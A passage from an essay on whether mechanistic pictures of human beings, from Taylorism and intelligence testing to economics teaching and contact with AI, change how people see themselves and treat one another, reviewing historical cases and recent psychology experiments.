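A psychologist's theory can affect a caseworker only if the caseworker has heard of it. In the London Review of Books essay *Making up people*, the philosopher Ian Hacking explained how a description can reach people and change them. Scientists classify people to study, help or control them, and the people change in response to the classification. The experts' earlier knowledge of them is then no longer quite true, so the experts revise the classification. Hacking called this the looping effect.

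Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms. At first patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and therapists had made looking for more personalities part of the therapy. Hacking leaves open whether the disorder was real. He claims that in 1955 being a multiple "was not a way to be a person", and that by 1985 some people experienced themselves as multiples and dealt with their families and employers as multiples.

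Hacking says a loop needs five elements: a classification, the people it covers, institutions, a body of supposed knowledge, and experts who produce and use that knowledge. A benefits office could have all five. Suppose the county follows the advice of Maynard, the software consultant, and traces errors to individual caseworkers. It would then have "high-error" and "low-error" staff, a personnel department that treats them differently, and consultants who explain the difference. Caseworkers may start to avoid complicated families and to think of a good day as one without errors. The county would then have to change its measure because the staff had adapted to it.

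The general claim that human beings are information processors fits Hacking's theory of the looping effect badly. Hacking (2007) limits his British Academy lecture, *Kinds of People*, to the kinds of people that the human sciences study, such as the obese or people at risk of suicide. "Information processor" covers everybody, so it doesn't single out some people for classification or treatment. The looping effect therefore makes it plausible that scores and categories change the workers and claimants they apply to, but it gives much less reason to think that a theory of the mind changes everyone who hears of it.

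Hacking also mentions a view he does not share, that treatments, rather than ideas, change people. If that view is right, the error rate in their pay review would change the county's caseworkers, and a chatbot that described their minds as processors would make little difference. People also often fight a classification, so a loop can end with them rejecting it. Gay people took control of categories that doctors had imposed on them, and some autistic people have told experts to stop trying to make them like everyone else.

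### The story of wounded pride

Freud (1920) argued in *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* that science had dealt three blows to human self-love. Copernicus showed that the earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that people descend from animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the conscious self is "not master in its own house". Freud was explaining why people disliked his theory. His account placed him alongside Copernicus and Darwin, and made his critics' objections look like hurt feelings.

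Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* points out that Freud was not the first to pair Copernicus with Darwin. Historians have long rejected the claim that Copernicus lowered humanity's standing. Physics Today's *The Copernican myths* reports Danielson's finding that most medieval thinkers took the earth's central position as a sign of its grossness, because they believed the
coarsest matter collected at the centre. Moving the earth into the heavens could therefore be seen as raising its status.

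Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, dates the familiar version of the story to between 1835 and 1925, long after Copernicus. He grants that it contains some truth, though mainly about the people who created it. He also explains that they liked this tale of humiliation so much because it flatters those who tell it. Their ancestors had supposedly drawn their dignity from a place in the universe that someone else had given them, while modern people could draw theirs from the courage and intelligence it took to discover the truth.

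Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is a fourth "decentering" revolution because it removes humans from their supposed place as the most intelligent beings. Machines can do this without being conscious, as long as they do what people thought only human minds could do. They say people needed years of study to understand earlier revolutions, whereas they meet this one every day in translation tools, recommendations and predictive text. The paper's co-authors include Hinton, whose views on machine knowledge Vallor had criticised.

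Stoffel's analysis supports the argument of Cambria and colleagues better than the old story does. If modern people consoled themselves for losing the centre of the universe by taking pride in their intellect, AI threatens that consolation. The remark about daily use is also plausible, since it matches what Gigerenzer and Goldstein say about psychologists. But the evidence that Cambria and colleagues offer is mostly about what machines can do. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which beat professional players at the board game Go. Researchers would have to ask people whether these successes changed their view of human beings.

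Cambria and colleagues also interpret reactions to AI in a way that makes their claim hard to refute. They say people who call AI a mere tool are in denial, and people who fear it are projecting their own anxieties. Freud treated resistance to psychoanalysis in much the same way. If both dismissal and alarm count as signs of a wound, it is hard to see what reaction would count as evidence against one.

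In any case, the revolution that Cambria and colleagues describe differs from the change that the worry depends on, because losing first place in intelligence does not make someone a machine. They hope that people will base their dignity on ethical responsibility and living well together instead of on being the cleverest. This is close to what Turkle's children did and what Leo wants. If it happened, AI would change how people see themselves and strengthen the values that people worry it will weaken.

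Darwin's supposed blow to human self-regard is the easiest to check against public opinion, at least in the United States. When Gallup first asked Americans about human origins in 1982, 44% said that God had created human beings in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. In 2024, more than 160 years after *On the Origin of Species*, 37% still said so. People can live in a society and rely on its medicine while rejecting its scientists' view of human beings.

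### What ordinary people believed

Historians know most about the people who wrote books, and even a book may mislead them about what its writer thought. The English edition of Freud's *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* refers to mental "charge". A translator's note explains that the German word literally means a state of being occupied, and "charge" comes from an analogy with electricity. A historian who searched English texts for electrical images of the mind would credit Freud with an image that his translator supplied.

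Large collections of texts can still show which metaphors for the mind were common. The literary scholar Brad Pasanek gathered thousands of examples from eighteenth-century writing for *Metaphors of Mind* (2015), and his headings include coinage, mirrors, rooms and writing. La Mettrie's contemporaries evidently had many older objects to compare the mind with. But a collection like this covers only people who published, and it doesn't show whether they believed what they wrote.

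The most useful survey, reported in *What People Believe About How Memory Works* (Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, 2011), covered a representative sample of 1,500 US adults. Of these, 63% agreed that human memory works like a video camera, recording events accurately so that people can review them later. Memory researchers reject this, because people partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it. Most of the public therefore accepted a machine comparison that experts did not, whereas the first link would lead us to expect such comparisons to spread from scholars to everyone else.

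The belief that memory works like a video camera could do real harm, for instance if it led jurors to trust a confident witness too much. But it is weak evidence that cameras changed how people see themselves. The survey question supplied the comparison, and people can overrate their memories without thinking that they are machines. Plato had already compared memory with a wax tablet that keeps the impression of whatever we press into it. No one ran the same survey before there were video cameras, so we can't tell whether the camera created the belief or only replaced the tablet as a way to describe it.

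## Did those changes in self-image weaken institutions?

The view that people are machines may damage an institution even if only managers, judges or legislators hold it. People in charge have at times treated workers as machines to be timed, judged people by a test score, and assumed that everyone calculates personal gain. Such views may have led them to do harm, or they may have already wanted to act that way and found the views useful. Dates help to tell these explanations apart, since a view can't have caused a policy that came before it.

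### The stopwatch at Watertown

Frederick Taylor, an engineer, thought that factory workers deliberately did far less than they could. In *Shop Management* (1903), he wrote that they did this mainly to keep employers from learning how fast the work could go. Employers who found out often cut the rate they paid for each piece. Taylor's remedy was time study. An observer with a stopwatch split a job into small movements, timed each one, dropped those that seemed useless and added up the remaining times to get a standard time for the job. Workers who met the standard earned extra pay.

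The method treated a worker much as an engineer treats a machine, but Taylor's descriptions of workers were less consistent. In 1911 he wrote that "in the future the system must be first", and he compared the ideal loader of pig iron to an ox. Yet he claimed that under his system each man "preserves his individuality". Copley (1923) opened his biography, *Frederick W. Taylor*, with that passage. When Taylor explained why workers worked slowly, he assumed that they were shrewd and knew exactly what their employer would do next.

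Army officers who admired Taylor tried his methods in several government workshops. According to *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), a Swedish essay, the early trials met little resistance. But in August 1911, an observer took a stopwatch into the foundry of the Watertown Arsenal, near Boston. The moulders, who made the moulds for metal castings, petitioned the commander, calling the practice humiliating and "un-American in principle". One of them then refused to let the observer time him. The commander dismissed him, the others walked out, and the strike lasted about a week.

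The political fight over Taylor's system began before the strike. Hirose (廣瀬, 2014) dates the first congressional hearings to the end of April 1911, more than three months earlier. A special committee of the House of Representatives took over in October and questioned Taylor for more than 12 hours in January 1912. Its chairman, William B. Wilson, was a former coal miner and union official. In an exchange that Copley quotes, Wilson asked whether a system adopted for profit would lead employers to follow the golden rule voluntarily, and Taylor replied, "If they had any sense, they would."

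Taylor relied on employers to value their workers properly, and Wilson asked what would protect workers from an employer who didn't. Congress did not act at first, and Wilson recommended no legislation in the committee's *Report* (1912). The unions kept up the pressure. From 1915, Congress included a condition in military spending bills that barred using the money to pay anyone who timed government workers with a stopwatch. It renewed the ban until 1949.

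At Watertown, a mechanical view of people provoked legislators into adding a protection for workers. If the worry were right, that view should have made them care less about protecting workers. But the protection was narrow, because private employers could go on using stopwatches, and many did.

The picture of the worker as a mechanism probably had little influence on what managers did. Employers wanted more output for less money long before Taylor, and time study gave them a way to get it. The picture may have mattered more to the moulders. They had ordinary reasons to fear for their pay, but the petition shows that they also resented what the stopwatch implied about them. That gave them an argument they could make in public, which Vallor says labour movements have always needed, and they had a union to make it for them.

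### Test scores and sterilisation

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published a set of tasks for finding schoolchildren who needed extra help. Binet warned against treating the result as a fixed amount of intelligence. Henry Goddard, who directed research at an institution in New Jersey, ignored the warning. He began using the tests in 1908, treated low intelligence as inherited, and in 1910 proposed the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of about eight to twelve. He was using a guide for teachers to judge people and their families. The score encouraged people to measure someone's worth by performance on tasks, as the worry predicts, although it was not a term for machines.

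The worst use of this idea was compulsory sterilisation. Thirty-one American states eventually had sterilisation programmes, and they sterilised almost 70,000 people, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* (1927). The Supreme Court approved the practice in the case of Carrie Buck, a young woman in a Virginia institution. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant, and she later said that their nephew had raped her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the Court's opinion, reprinted in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), that the country could ask such "lesser sacrifices" of people who "sap the strength of the State". He compared the operation to compulsory vaccination and concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

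Holmes relied on the Virginia court's findings and on "months of observation", and cited no test score. Scores did play a part at the trial in 1924, where witnesses put the mental age of Buck, then 18, at nine and her mother's at just under eight. The evidence about Buck's baby was much thinner. The baby, who later made her school's honour roll, was about seven months old when a social worker testified that she had a look that was "not quite normal".

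Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, the year before Goddard began using Binet's tasks, so the tests did not create the policy. Such laws rested mainly on a belief in inherited defects and a wish to save money. According to Encyclopedia Virginia, Virginia's legislators reasoned that the state could release many of the people it was supporting if they could no longer have children, and that these people might then support themselves.

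Intelligence tests probably widened the group at risk of sterilisation. Goddard's "morons" often looked and talked like everybody else, so a test score allowed an institution to classify someone whose neighbours had noticed nothing wrong. Buck had made normal progress at school until her foster parents took her out. It is hard to say how many of the 70,000 would have escaped without the tests, since doctors and superintendents could also condemn people for their behaviour, their poverty or having a child outside marriage.

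The case fits poorly with the claim that weaker values lead to weaker institutions, because Virginia's institutions did what the law required in most respects. The law required a named superintendent to state his reasons, the patient to receive notice and a guardian, and a board to hold a hearing. The patient could then appeal, and Buck's case went through three courts. Formally, Buck had several of the forums that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. But her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a former director of the institution and a friend of the man who had drafted the law, and he called no witnesses.

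So a low view of certain people can do great harm without first weakening an institution, a possibility that the chain of four links leaves out. The case is also weak evidence about self-image in the strict sense, since the judges and doctors did not think of themselves as imbeciles. Holmes contrasted Buck with "the best citizens". A view of humans as machines would apply to the judge as well as the patient, and might make him either more careful or less.

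### Do economics students become selfish?

Economics allows a more direct test of whether a view of human nature weakens people's values, because researchers can compare people who have studied it with people who haven't. Most introductory economics textbooks describe a person who weighs only his own costs and benefits. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) asked whether students who learn this model start to behave like it.

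Students played a prisoner's dilemma for real money. In each game, two players privately chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Defecting therefore earned a player a dollar more whatever the other player did, yet two cooperators each earned more than two defectors. The students met in groups of three, talked for a while, and then played once with each of the others. The experimenters added a random sum to the payments so that nobody could work out who had defected.

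Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. Part of the gap arose because more of the economics majors were men, who defected more often. Frank and colleagues still found economics majors about 17 percentage points more likely to defect after allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game. When players could promise to cooperate, the gap almost disappeared, with economics majors defecting in 28.6% of their choices and other students in 25.9%. Most of the economics students kept their promises, even though nobody could enforce them and someone seeking only their own gain would have ignored them.

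The gap may have existed before these students studied economics. To test whether training had an effect, Frank and colleagues compared students in their first two years with students in their last two, in games without promises. The defection rate was 73.7% among economics majors in the earlier years and 70.0% in the later years, while among other students it fell from 53.7% to 40.2%. These were different students at different stages, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed. The researchers also asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would report a billing error or return a lost $100. More students became less honest in their answers over a course that stressed self-interest than over a course in astronomy. The researchers called the evidence for a training effect "clearly less compelling" than the evidence for a gap.

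Later researchers often attributed the gap to who chooses to study economics. Frey and Meier (2003) studied real gifts by University of Zurich students to two funds, one of which helped students in need, and attributed business students' greater selfishness to selection. According to Grant's account of the Swiss figures, 71% of future economics students gave before their first lecture, compared with 75% of other students. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation*, Yezer (1996) reported that economics students cooperated more than others in real life. In *University students, economics education, and self-interest*, Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde (2023) reviewed 29 studies and found that most reported a gap. But they rated 72% of the studies at high risk of selection bias and could not say whether teaching or selection was responsible.

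Better-designed recent studies mostly find that economics courses have little effect on students' generosity. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative* (Girardi, 2024) describes a study of 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who played games for money at the beginning and end of a term. Those taking intermediate microeconomics started slightly less generous than those taking a nutrition course, but the two groups changed in much the same way. One term may be too short to change students' character.

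Lin (2022), in *Three Essays on Development in China*, studied a longer exposure with something close to random assignment. At one Chinese university, students' scores on the national entrance exam decide which majors they can enter. Lin and two co-authors surveyed 989 students who had listed an economics or business major first and scored close to the cut-off, 493 of whom got in. Apart from a few exam points, those who got in were nearly identical to those who didn't. Studying economics made students expect other people to be more selfish, but it did not change how generous they were overall.

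That result may matter for institutions, because a manager who remains generous but expects everyone else to cheat may replace trust with monitoring. However, Yezer makes a fair point that if students begin with too rosy a view of other people, a course that corrects it has taught them something true.

However, in a more recent study, *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values*, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) followed more than 900 students on a business and economics degree and found that they became less prosocial than a comparable group, with younger students changing most. Business teaching may explain more of this than economic theory does. *The impact of economics on the beliefs and values of business students*, a survey at a Belgian business school, found that some of the business students' values changed within a year, while the economics students' values did not. The textbook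 picture of people as calculators therefore probably has little effect, if any, on students' own kindness. None of these researchers asked whether the students had come to see themselves as calculators.

### What judges did after an economics course

The closest test of whether such a model changes an institution comes from American courts. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of US federal judges took an intensive two- or three-week economics course founded by the law professor Henry Manne. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compared each judge's decisions before and after attending. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. The course was often oversubscribed and admitted judges in order of application, so enthusiasm for economics is unlikely to explain the whole change.

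An earlier draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu's *Ideas Have Consequences* (2021), found that judges became about 15% more likely to vote against labour and environmental agencies. In simpler comparisons, the chance that a defendant went to prison rose by about five percentage points. With the fullest controls, the estimated rise fell to between two and three points and was no longer statistically significant.

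A picture of the person seems most likely to have mattered in sentencing. The course taught deterrence theory, which went against a common view of crime as a product of illness or circumstance, but Ash and colleagues think the judges added the theory to their existing views on punishment and did not give those up. In deterrence theory, a criminal weighs the gain from a crime against the expected penalty, which is the probability of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment. If a theft brings in $100 and the police catch one thief in ten, only a fine above $1,000 makes theft unprofitable on average. If they catch half, a fine above $200 is enough. Police are expensive, so a judge who reasons this way may prefer to raise the penalty.

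But the course taught judges much more than a view of human nature, including a distrust of regulation, and business and conservative foundations paid for it. Manne recalled that he related his appeal "heavily to antitrust" when he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, and all eleven paid. They presumably wanted friendlier rulings, whatever judges thought about human nature. The funders had their motives before the course was taught, but the course still seems to have changed what judges did. This is good evidence that ideas can change an institution's decisions, but weaker evidence that a view of human nature was the idea responsible. The courts themselves did not decay either, and a judge who rules against an agency may even be holding it to account.

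### When the same picture went with mercy

Two centuries before Manne's course, reformers used the calculating view of people to argue for milder punishment. In *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese writer Cesare Beccaria compared self-interest to gravity, a constant force that a legislator can redirect but not remove. He concluded that a penalty should outweigh the gain from a crime by just enough to deter it, and that anything more was tyranny. He opposed torture and the death penalty. He thought a moderate punishment that was certain would deter people better than a terrible one they hoped to escape, so in the theft example, he would want to raise the chance of getting caught.

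Beccaria and the economists who taught the judges started from much the same picture of the person but drew opposite conclusions about how severe punishment should be. They disagreed about what policing costs and how much a prisoner's suffering matters, and that picture doesn't determine the answer to either question.

Philosophers who thought of people as matter in motion were often lenient too. For La Mettrie, William Godwin and Joseph Priestley, this view removed a reason to hate people. La Mettrie, the author of *Man a Machine*, wished all judges could be excellent physicians, because he thought many criminals were ill. Godwin wrote in 1793 that "the assassin cannot help the murder he commits any more than the dagger", and saw little point in making anyone suffer for the past. Priestley, a chemist and minister who believed people are entirely material, campaigned for the civil rights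 of religious dissenters and against the slave trade.

Grand Duke Leopold of Tuscany, who admired Beccaria, abolished the death penalty in 1786. His brother, the emperor Joseph II, largely abolished it in Austria the next year, but put convicts to work hauling barges up the Danube, and many died. Jeremy Bentham, who thought pain and pleasure govern everything people do, wanted milder punishments and eventually supported votes for almost all men. He also spent years promoting what he called "a mill for grinding rogues honest", a prison in which an unseen inspector could watch every inmate.

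If we doubt that the picture caused harm at Watertown or in Virginia, we should also doubt that it deserves full credit for these reforms. Frederick the Great abolished most judicial torture in Prussia in 1740, 24 years before Beccaria's book. The legal historian John Langbein argues that torture declined across Europe largely because judges had gained the power to impose lesser penalties on weaker evidence, so they no longer needed confessions. Many prison reformers were devout Christians who rejected materialism. Still, the Enlightenment cases show that a mechanical view of people need not lead to cruelty.

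### Who could fight back

If the same picture can go with protection in one place and abuse in another, something else must decide the outcome, perhaps the power of the people it describes. The Watertown moulders had votes, a union and a skill that the army couldn't easily replace. The army also depended on Congress for money, so legislators could end the use of the stopwatch by refusing to pay for it. Workers in private factories often had votes and skills too, but Congress didn't pay their wages, and they had to bargain with each employer.

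Britain is a useful comparison with Virginia. British psychologists used intelligence tests, and many educated people believed that the wrong families were having too many children. In 1931 the House of Commons nevertheless rejected, by 167 votes to 89, a bill that would have allowed only voluntary sterilisation. Catholics opposed it on religious grounds, and Labour members suspected that doctors would use it on the poor. People whom doctors might have labelled defective had little power themselves, but they had allies in Parliament who could vote against the bill.

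Courts helped when the people in danger had somebody who would argue seriously for them. When Oklahoma planned to sterilise repeat offenders, convicts there raised money for their own lawyers. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down the Oklahoma law, partly because it spared embezzlers while sterilising thieves. As Milestone Documents' *Buck v. Bell* points out, that ruling left the decision against Carrie Buck in place, and states went on sterilising psychiatric patients and people with intellectual disabilities into the 1970s. The convicts' power to defend themselves is not the only possible explanation for their win. By 1942 many scientists had turned against eugenics and Nazi Germany had made it an embarrassment, and a handful of famous cases can't separate these causes.

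Caseworkers in a county benefits office are more like the moulders than like Buck. They vote, many belong to unions, and the office has so far needed them. Claimants are much freer than Buck was, and the people whom MiDAS accused eventually won in court, but claimants have less to withhold than caseworkers do. AI threatens the caseworkers' power to stop the office by walking out, an advantage the moulders also had. If software can do their work, caseworkers have to rely on voters and judges who still think a human decision is worth paying for.

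## Does contact with AI change how people see human beings?

The voters and judges caseworkers may come to depend on are using AI themselves, which could change how much they value human decisions. Psychologists have begun to test this by showing people a robot, an article about AI or a chatbot's answers, and then asking them about human beings. They usually decide at random who sees what, so unlike Turkle's interviews with children, the experiments can provide good evidence that the material caused a difference between the groups. Most of them concern the first link, the claim that AI changes self-understanding, and a few also test whether people then treat one another worse.

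Many of these psychologists divide the mind into agency, the capacity to plan, remember, communicate and act on purpose, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, joy and fear. People credit AI with some agency but hardly any experience. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, and on average they judged ChatGPT to be about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. So anyone who starts to see people as more like a chatbot will probably see them as less able to feel.

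### Robots that seem to have feelings

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that seeing more humanity in machines can lead people to see less of it in one another. They start from an older finding about comparisons. People who have just thought about a politician caught in a scandal trust politicians in general less, because the example has become part of their picture of the group. Psychologists call this shift towards the example assimilation. An extreme example can push the judgement away instead, which they call contrast. People rate themselves as more athletic when they compare themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, but less athletic when they compare themselves with Michael Jordan.

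A robot that appears to have feelings may be similar enough to people that they include it in their idea of what humans are like. They still think it has much less of a mind than a person, so including it lowers their view of humans.

In the first of five main studies, 195 people watched a short video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, with half seeing it dance and half seeing it do parkour. They then rated their support for three changes at work: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse staff wear a wristband that tracks every movement. On a scale of 1 to 7, support averaged 3.04 in the dance group and 2.64 in the parkour group, though most people in both groups disliked the ideas. The difference between the groups was 0.38 standard deviations, so a random member of the dance group would be more supportive than a random member of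 the parkour group about 61% of the time. Both groups liked human beings in general about equally, so the dance had not simply made people more misanthropic.

In their third study, Kim and McGill tested which kind of machine has this effect. They had 651 people read about one of three invented programs. EmpathicMind offered therapy and responded to subtle emotions, InsightMind made intricate medical diagnoses, and a simpler program summarised survey answers. Participants then rated people in general on two kinds of dehumanisation. Mechanistic dehumanisation means seeing people as cold, interchangeable and unfeeling, like machines, while animalistic dehumanisation means seeing them as crude and lacking self-restraint. Mechanistic dehumanisation averaged 3.13 out of 7 after the therapy program, 2.84 after the diagnostic one and 2.77 after the survey tool. Only the therapy program differed reliably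 from the others, and animalistic dehumanisation did not differ significantly between the groups.

This result fits poorly with the usual form of the worry. Vallor expects people to think less of themselves when they compare themselves with machines that outperform them at tasks, but here a clever machine had no detectable effect, while a sympathetic one did. If the result carries over to the county benefits office, software that checks incomes would not change people's view of the caseworkers, while a chatbot that comforted claimants might lower it.

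The second study, with 451 participants, tested the effect of contrast. It used the same two videos, but half the participants also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. The study then measured how far participants dehumanised people in general, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary robot | Robot with superhuman vision |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Parkour | 2.99 | 3.16 |

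The dance lowered people's view of humanity when the robot was described as ordinary, but raised it when the robot was described as superhuman. Kim and McGill explain that the extra powers made the robot too unlike a person to count as an example of one, so people compared humans with it instead. But averaged over both descriptions, the dancing robot and the parkour robot left people with the same view of humanity, a score of about 3.1. A company could apparently cancel the harm by describing its robot as having powers such as X-ray vision. The finding doesn't quite answer Vallor's complaint about the word "superhuman", because X-ray vision is closer to the strength of the forklift in her example than to the human work that AI now does.

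### A gift card and a quarter

Two of the studies measured choices with real consequences. In one, 280 people read an article that either praised AI's emotional skill or stressed its limits. They then rated AI and a random stranger from 0 (a mindless object) to 100 (a fully mature human). The praise raised AI's average rating from 27 to 41 and lowered the stranger's from 83 to 78. Nearly three quarters of the narrowing between them came from a better opinion of AI, and people still rated the stranger far higher.

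The participants next read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between a $25 Amazon gift card and a $25 Costco one, to receive if they won a draw. About 65% of those who had read the praise chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In the last study, 331 people read about a customer-service assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of human customer-service staff. About 37% donated it when the assistant adapted to customers' emotions, compared with 50% when it only summarised their details.

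These gaps are large for such a brief exposure, but the acts are tiny and people performed them within minutes. Kim and McGill say only that the exposure changed attitudes and behaviour "at least transiently". The title of LSE's press release, *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, leaves out this caution.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from a lower view of people. Someone who has just read that AI is astonishing may feel more favourable towards a technology company, regardless of how they see its warehouse staff. In the gift-card study, the statistical path from a higher view of AI to a lower view of people to choosing Amazon had a coefficient of 0.04, while the overall effect was 0.51. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the path seems to explain only a small part of the choice.

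One item in the measure of dehumanisation may also be flawed. It asked whether people are "mechanical and cold, like a robot", a comparison that could mean something different to someone who has just watched a robot dance.

Several results are statistically fragile. If the articles had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one in gift cards about one time in 28. Kim and McGill registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they selected convenient results, but another team should repeat the work and include a group of people who see no AI. The five main studies compare one kind of AI with another, so they can't show whether AI overall raises or lowers people's view of each other.

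### What people stress when they read about AI

When AlphaGo was beating the best human Go players, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing such news often turned to what AI couldn't yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested whether this defensiveness changes people's ideas about human nature. They listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and implementing rules, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as feeling love, having a sense of humour and being moral. The 200 people they surveyed rated humans above AI on all 20 traits, but by a much wider margin on the distinctive ones.

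Santoro and Monin had about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable abilities of trees, then rate how essential various traits are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that distinguish humans from AI. They didn't give lower ratings to logic and the other traits that humans share with AI, although the researchers had expected them to. Across five studies with 5,111 participants, the researchers also checked whether people were just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, and found that merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

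This is contrast rather than assimilation, which counts against the first link as stated. Turkle heard something similar from children, but they stressed feeling. The distinctive traits on Santoro and Monin's list also include holding beliefs and being moral. A caseworker needs both when she decides whether to excuse a missed deadline. But a voter could consider morality essential to being human and still not see why an office needs it to process forms.

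The effect may also be temporary. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They ask whether people who now use such tools every day still react the same way. The boundary between the two lists has also moved, because chatbots now make jokes and present themselves as having personalities.

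Monin told Simmons that the effect was "probably already happening at a much broader scale in society". This is an informed guess, which assumes that years of contact with AI have the same effect as reading one article, only stronger. People may instead get used to AI.

### Planning and thinking

An experiment in China found that people may concede some areas to machines. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed that people who lose their lead in one area protect their distinctiveness by deciding that the area matters less. Similarly, a school that starts losing at football might decide that music matters more.

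The first of three experiments split 240 people into three equal groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little agency, and the third read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 in the group that read about capable robots, 5.20 in the group that read about limited ones and 5.01 in the group that read nothing. The two reading groups differed by 0.59 standard deviations.

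The second experiment repeated the comparison with 350 people, and those who read about capable robots again rated agency as less essential to humans. Ratings of experience, such as having desires and emotions, did not change. The same readers also agreed more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring, with an average of 5.10 out of 7 against 4.09. The third experiment tested whether this blurring itself makes agency seem less essential. Its 330 participants were told either that robots' behaviour showed humanlike agency or that it didn't. Those told that it did rated agency as less essential to humans, but the difference between the groups accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in answers.

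The scale measures whether people consider thinking more essential to humans or to robots, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that they value human thinking less. Someone who learns that robots can plan could move her answer towards the middle because planning now seems essential to a robot, while valuing human planning as much as before. Even the lowest average, 4.65, is on the human side of the midpoint. The result would be the most worrying of the group if it did show that people see planning and thinking as less central to being human, because they would then have less reason to object when software takes over these parts of a caseworker's role in decisions.

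Xu and colleagues offer two reasons why their results differed from Santoro and Monin's. First, some of the shared traits in the American studies, such as doing computations and detecting sounds, had long seemed common to people and machines, so these traits had little prestige to lose. Second, the American studies compared people who had AI in mind with people who didn't, whereas both groups in the second Chinese experiment were thinking about robots, which may already have raised the importance they placed on feeling to its maximum. Culture could be a third reason, since all the participants in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* were Chinese. Nobody can tell which explanation is right until someone gives the same questions to people in both countries.

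### My mind and everyone else's

Kim and McGill studied how people see others, and left open how people's views of themselves might change. They suggested that employees working alongside humanlike machines might accept worse conditions, or might hold more firmly to their own humanity. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) provides some evidence for the second possibility. Participants rated their own agency and experience, and how unique each is to humans, before and after seeing responses from a language model. Afterwards, they rated their own minds more highly but considered agency and experience less unique to humans.

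The two changes are compatible. People can feel surer that they think and suffer, and also suspect that other things might. They would then keep their self-respect, but the argument that only a human being can do a caseworker's job would be somewhat weaker. In a before-and-after comparison, though, people may answer differently the second time because they have had longer to think about the question.

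If people come to think less of others but not of themselves, we should worry most about people with power. An official who sees claimants as somewhat mechanical and himself as fully human would resemble the judges and doctors in Carrie Buck's case. No experiment has yet shown both views in the same group of participants, because Kim and McGill measured how people see others, while Jacobs and colleagues measured how people see themselves.

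The way a question is asked can also change the answer. In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs reports that people preferred human-made art to AI-made art more strongly when they had to choose between the two than when they rated each separately. An office that asked claimants to rate a caseworker and a program separately might therefore underestimate how many would choose the caseworker.

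### Robots as outsiders

Contact with machines could also make people feel closer to one another. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), Jackson, Castelo and Gray reasoned that differences of race or religion would look smaller next to the difference between humans and robots. They tested this in six studies with more than 3,300 people.

In one study, 599 people rated from 1 to 100 how they would feel about having an immigrant, or someone of another religion, race or sexual orientation, in roles such as their doctor, their boss or their child's spouse. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles. That half rated the human groups nearly eight points more favourably. This may be partly an effect of the scale, because people may rate any human higher when they are also rating a robot.

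Another study is harder to explain that way. The researchers asked 729 people to act as treasurer of an imaginary community and give workers bonuses of up to $200 each. An equal split would have given each worker $100. When the community was entirely human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less on average than white workers. When it included robots, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero.

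The average effect across the six studies was about a quarter of a standard deviation. One study, in which 583 people wrote a short essay, found no overall change in prejudice, although those who wrote about robot workers placed more human groups in the same category as themselves. Jackson and colleagues suspected that the lack of overall change was due to chance or a distracting task.

Their evidence from outside the laboratory is less encouraging. Among 37 nations, those that automated fastest over 42 years also saw larger increases in prejudice, and rising unemployment partly explained the connection. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes similar findings by Adam Waytz and colleagues. People who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies, and people who imagined losing their job to a robot were more likely to say that immigrant workers should be laid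 off first.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that the effect of contact with AI depends on what people think a robot is. A humanoid robot looks like a member of another group, which makes all humans look like a single group. People who lose work to a self-checkout till, which looks more like an economic change, may blame others competing for jobs. The software in a benefits office has no face, so it is closer to the till. Caseworkers who lost their jobs to it would not necessarily feel more solidarity with the claimants.

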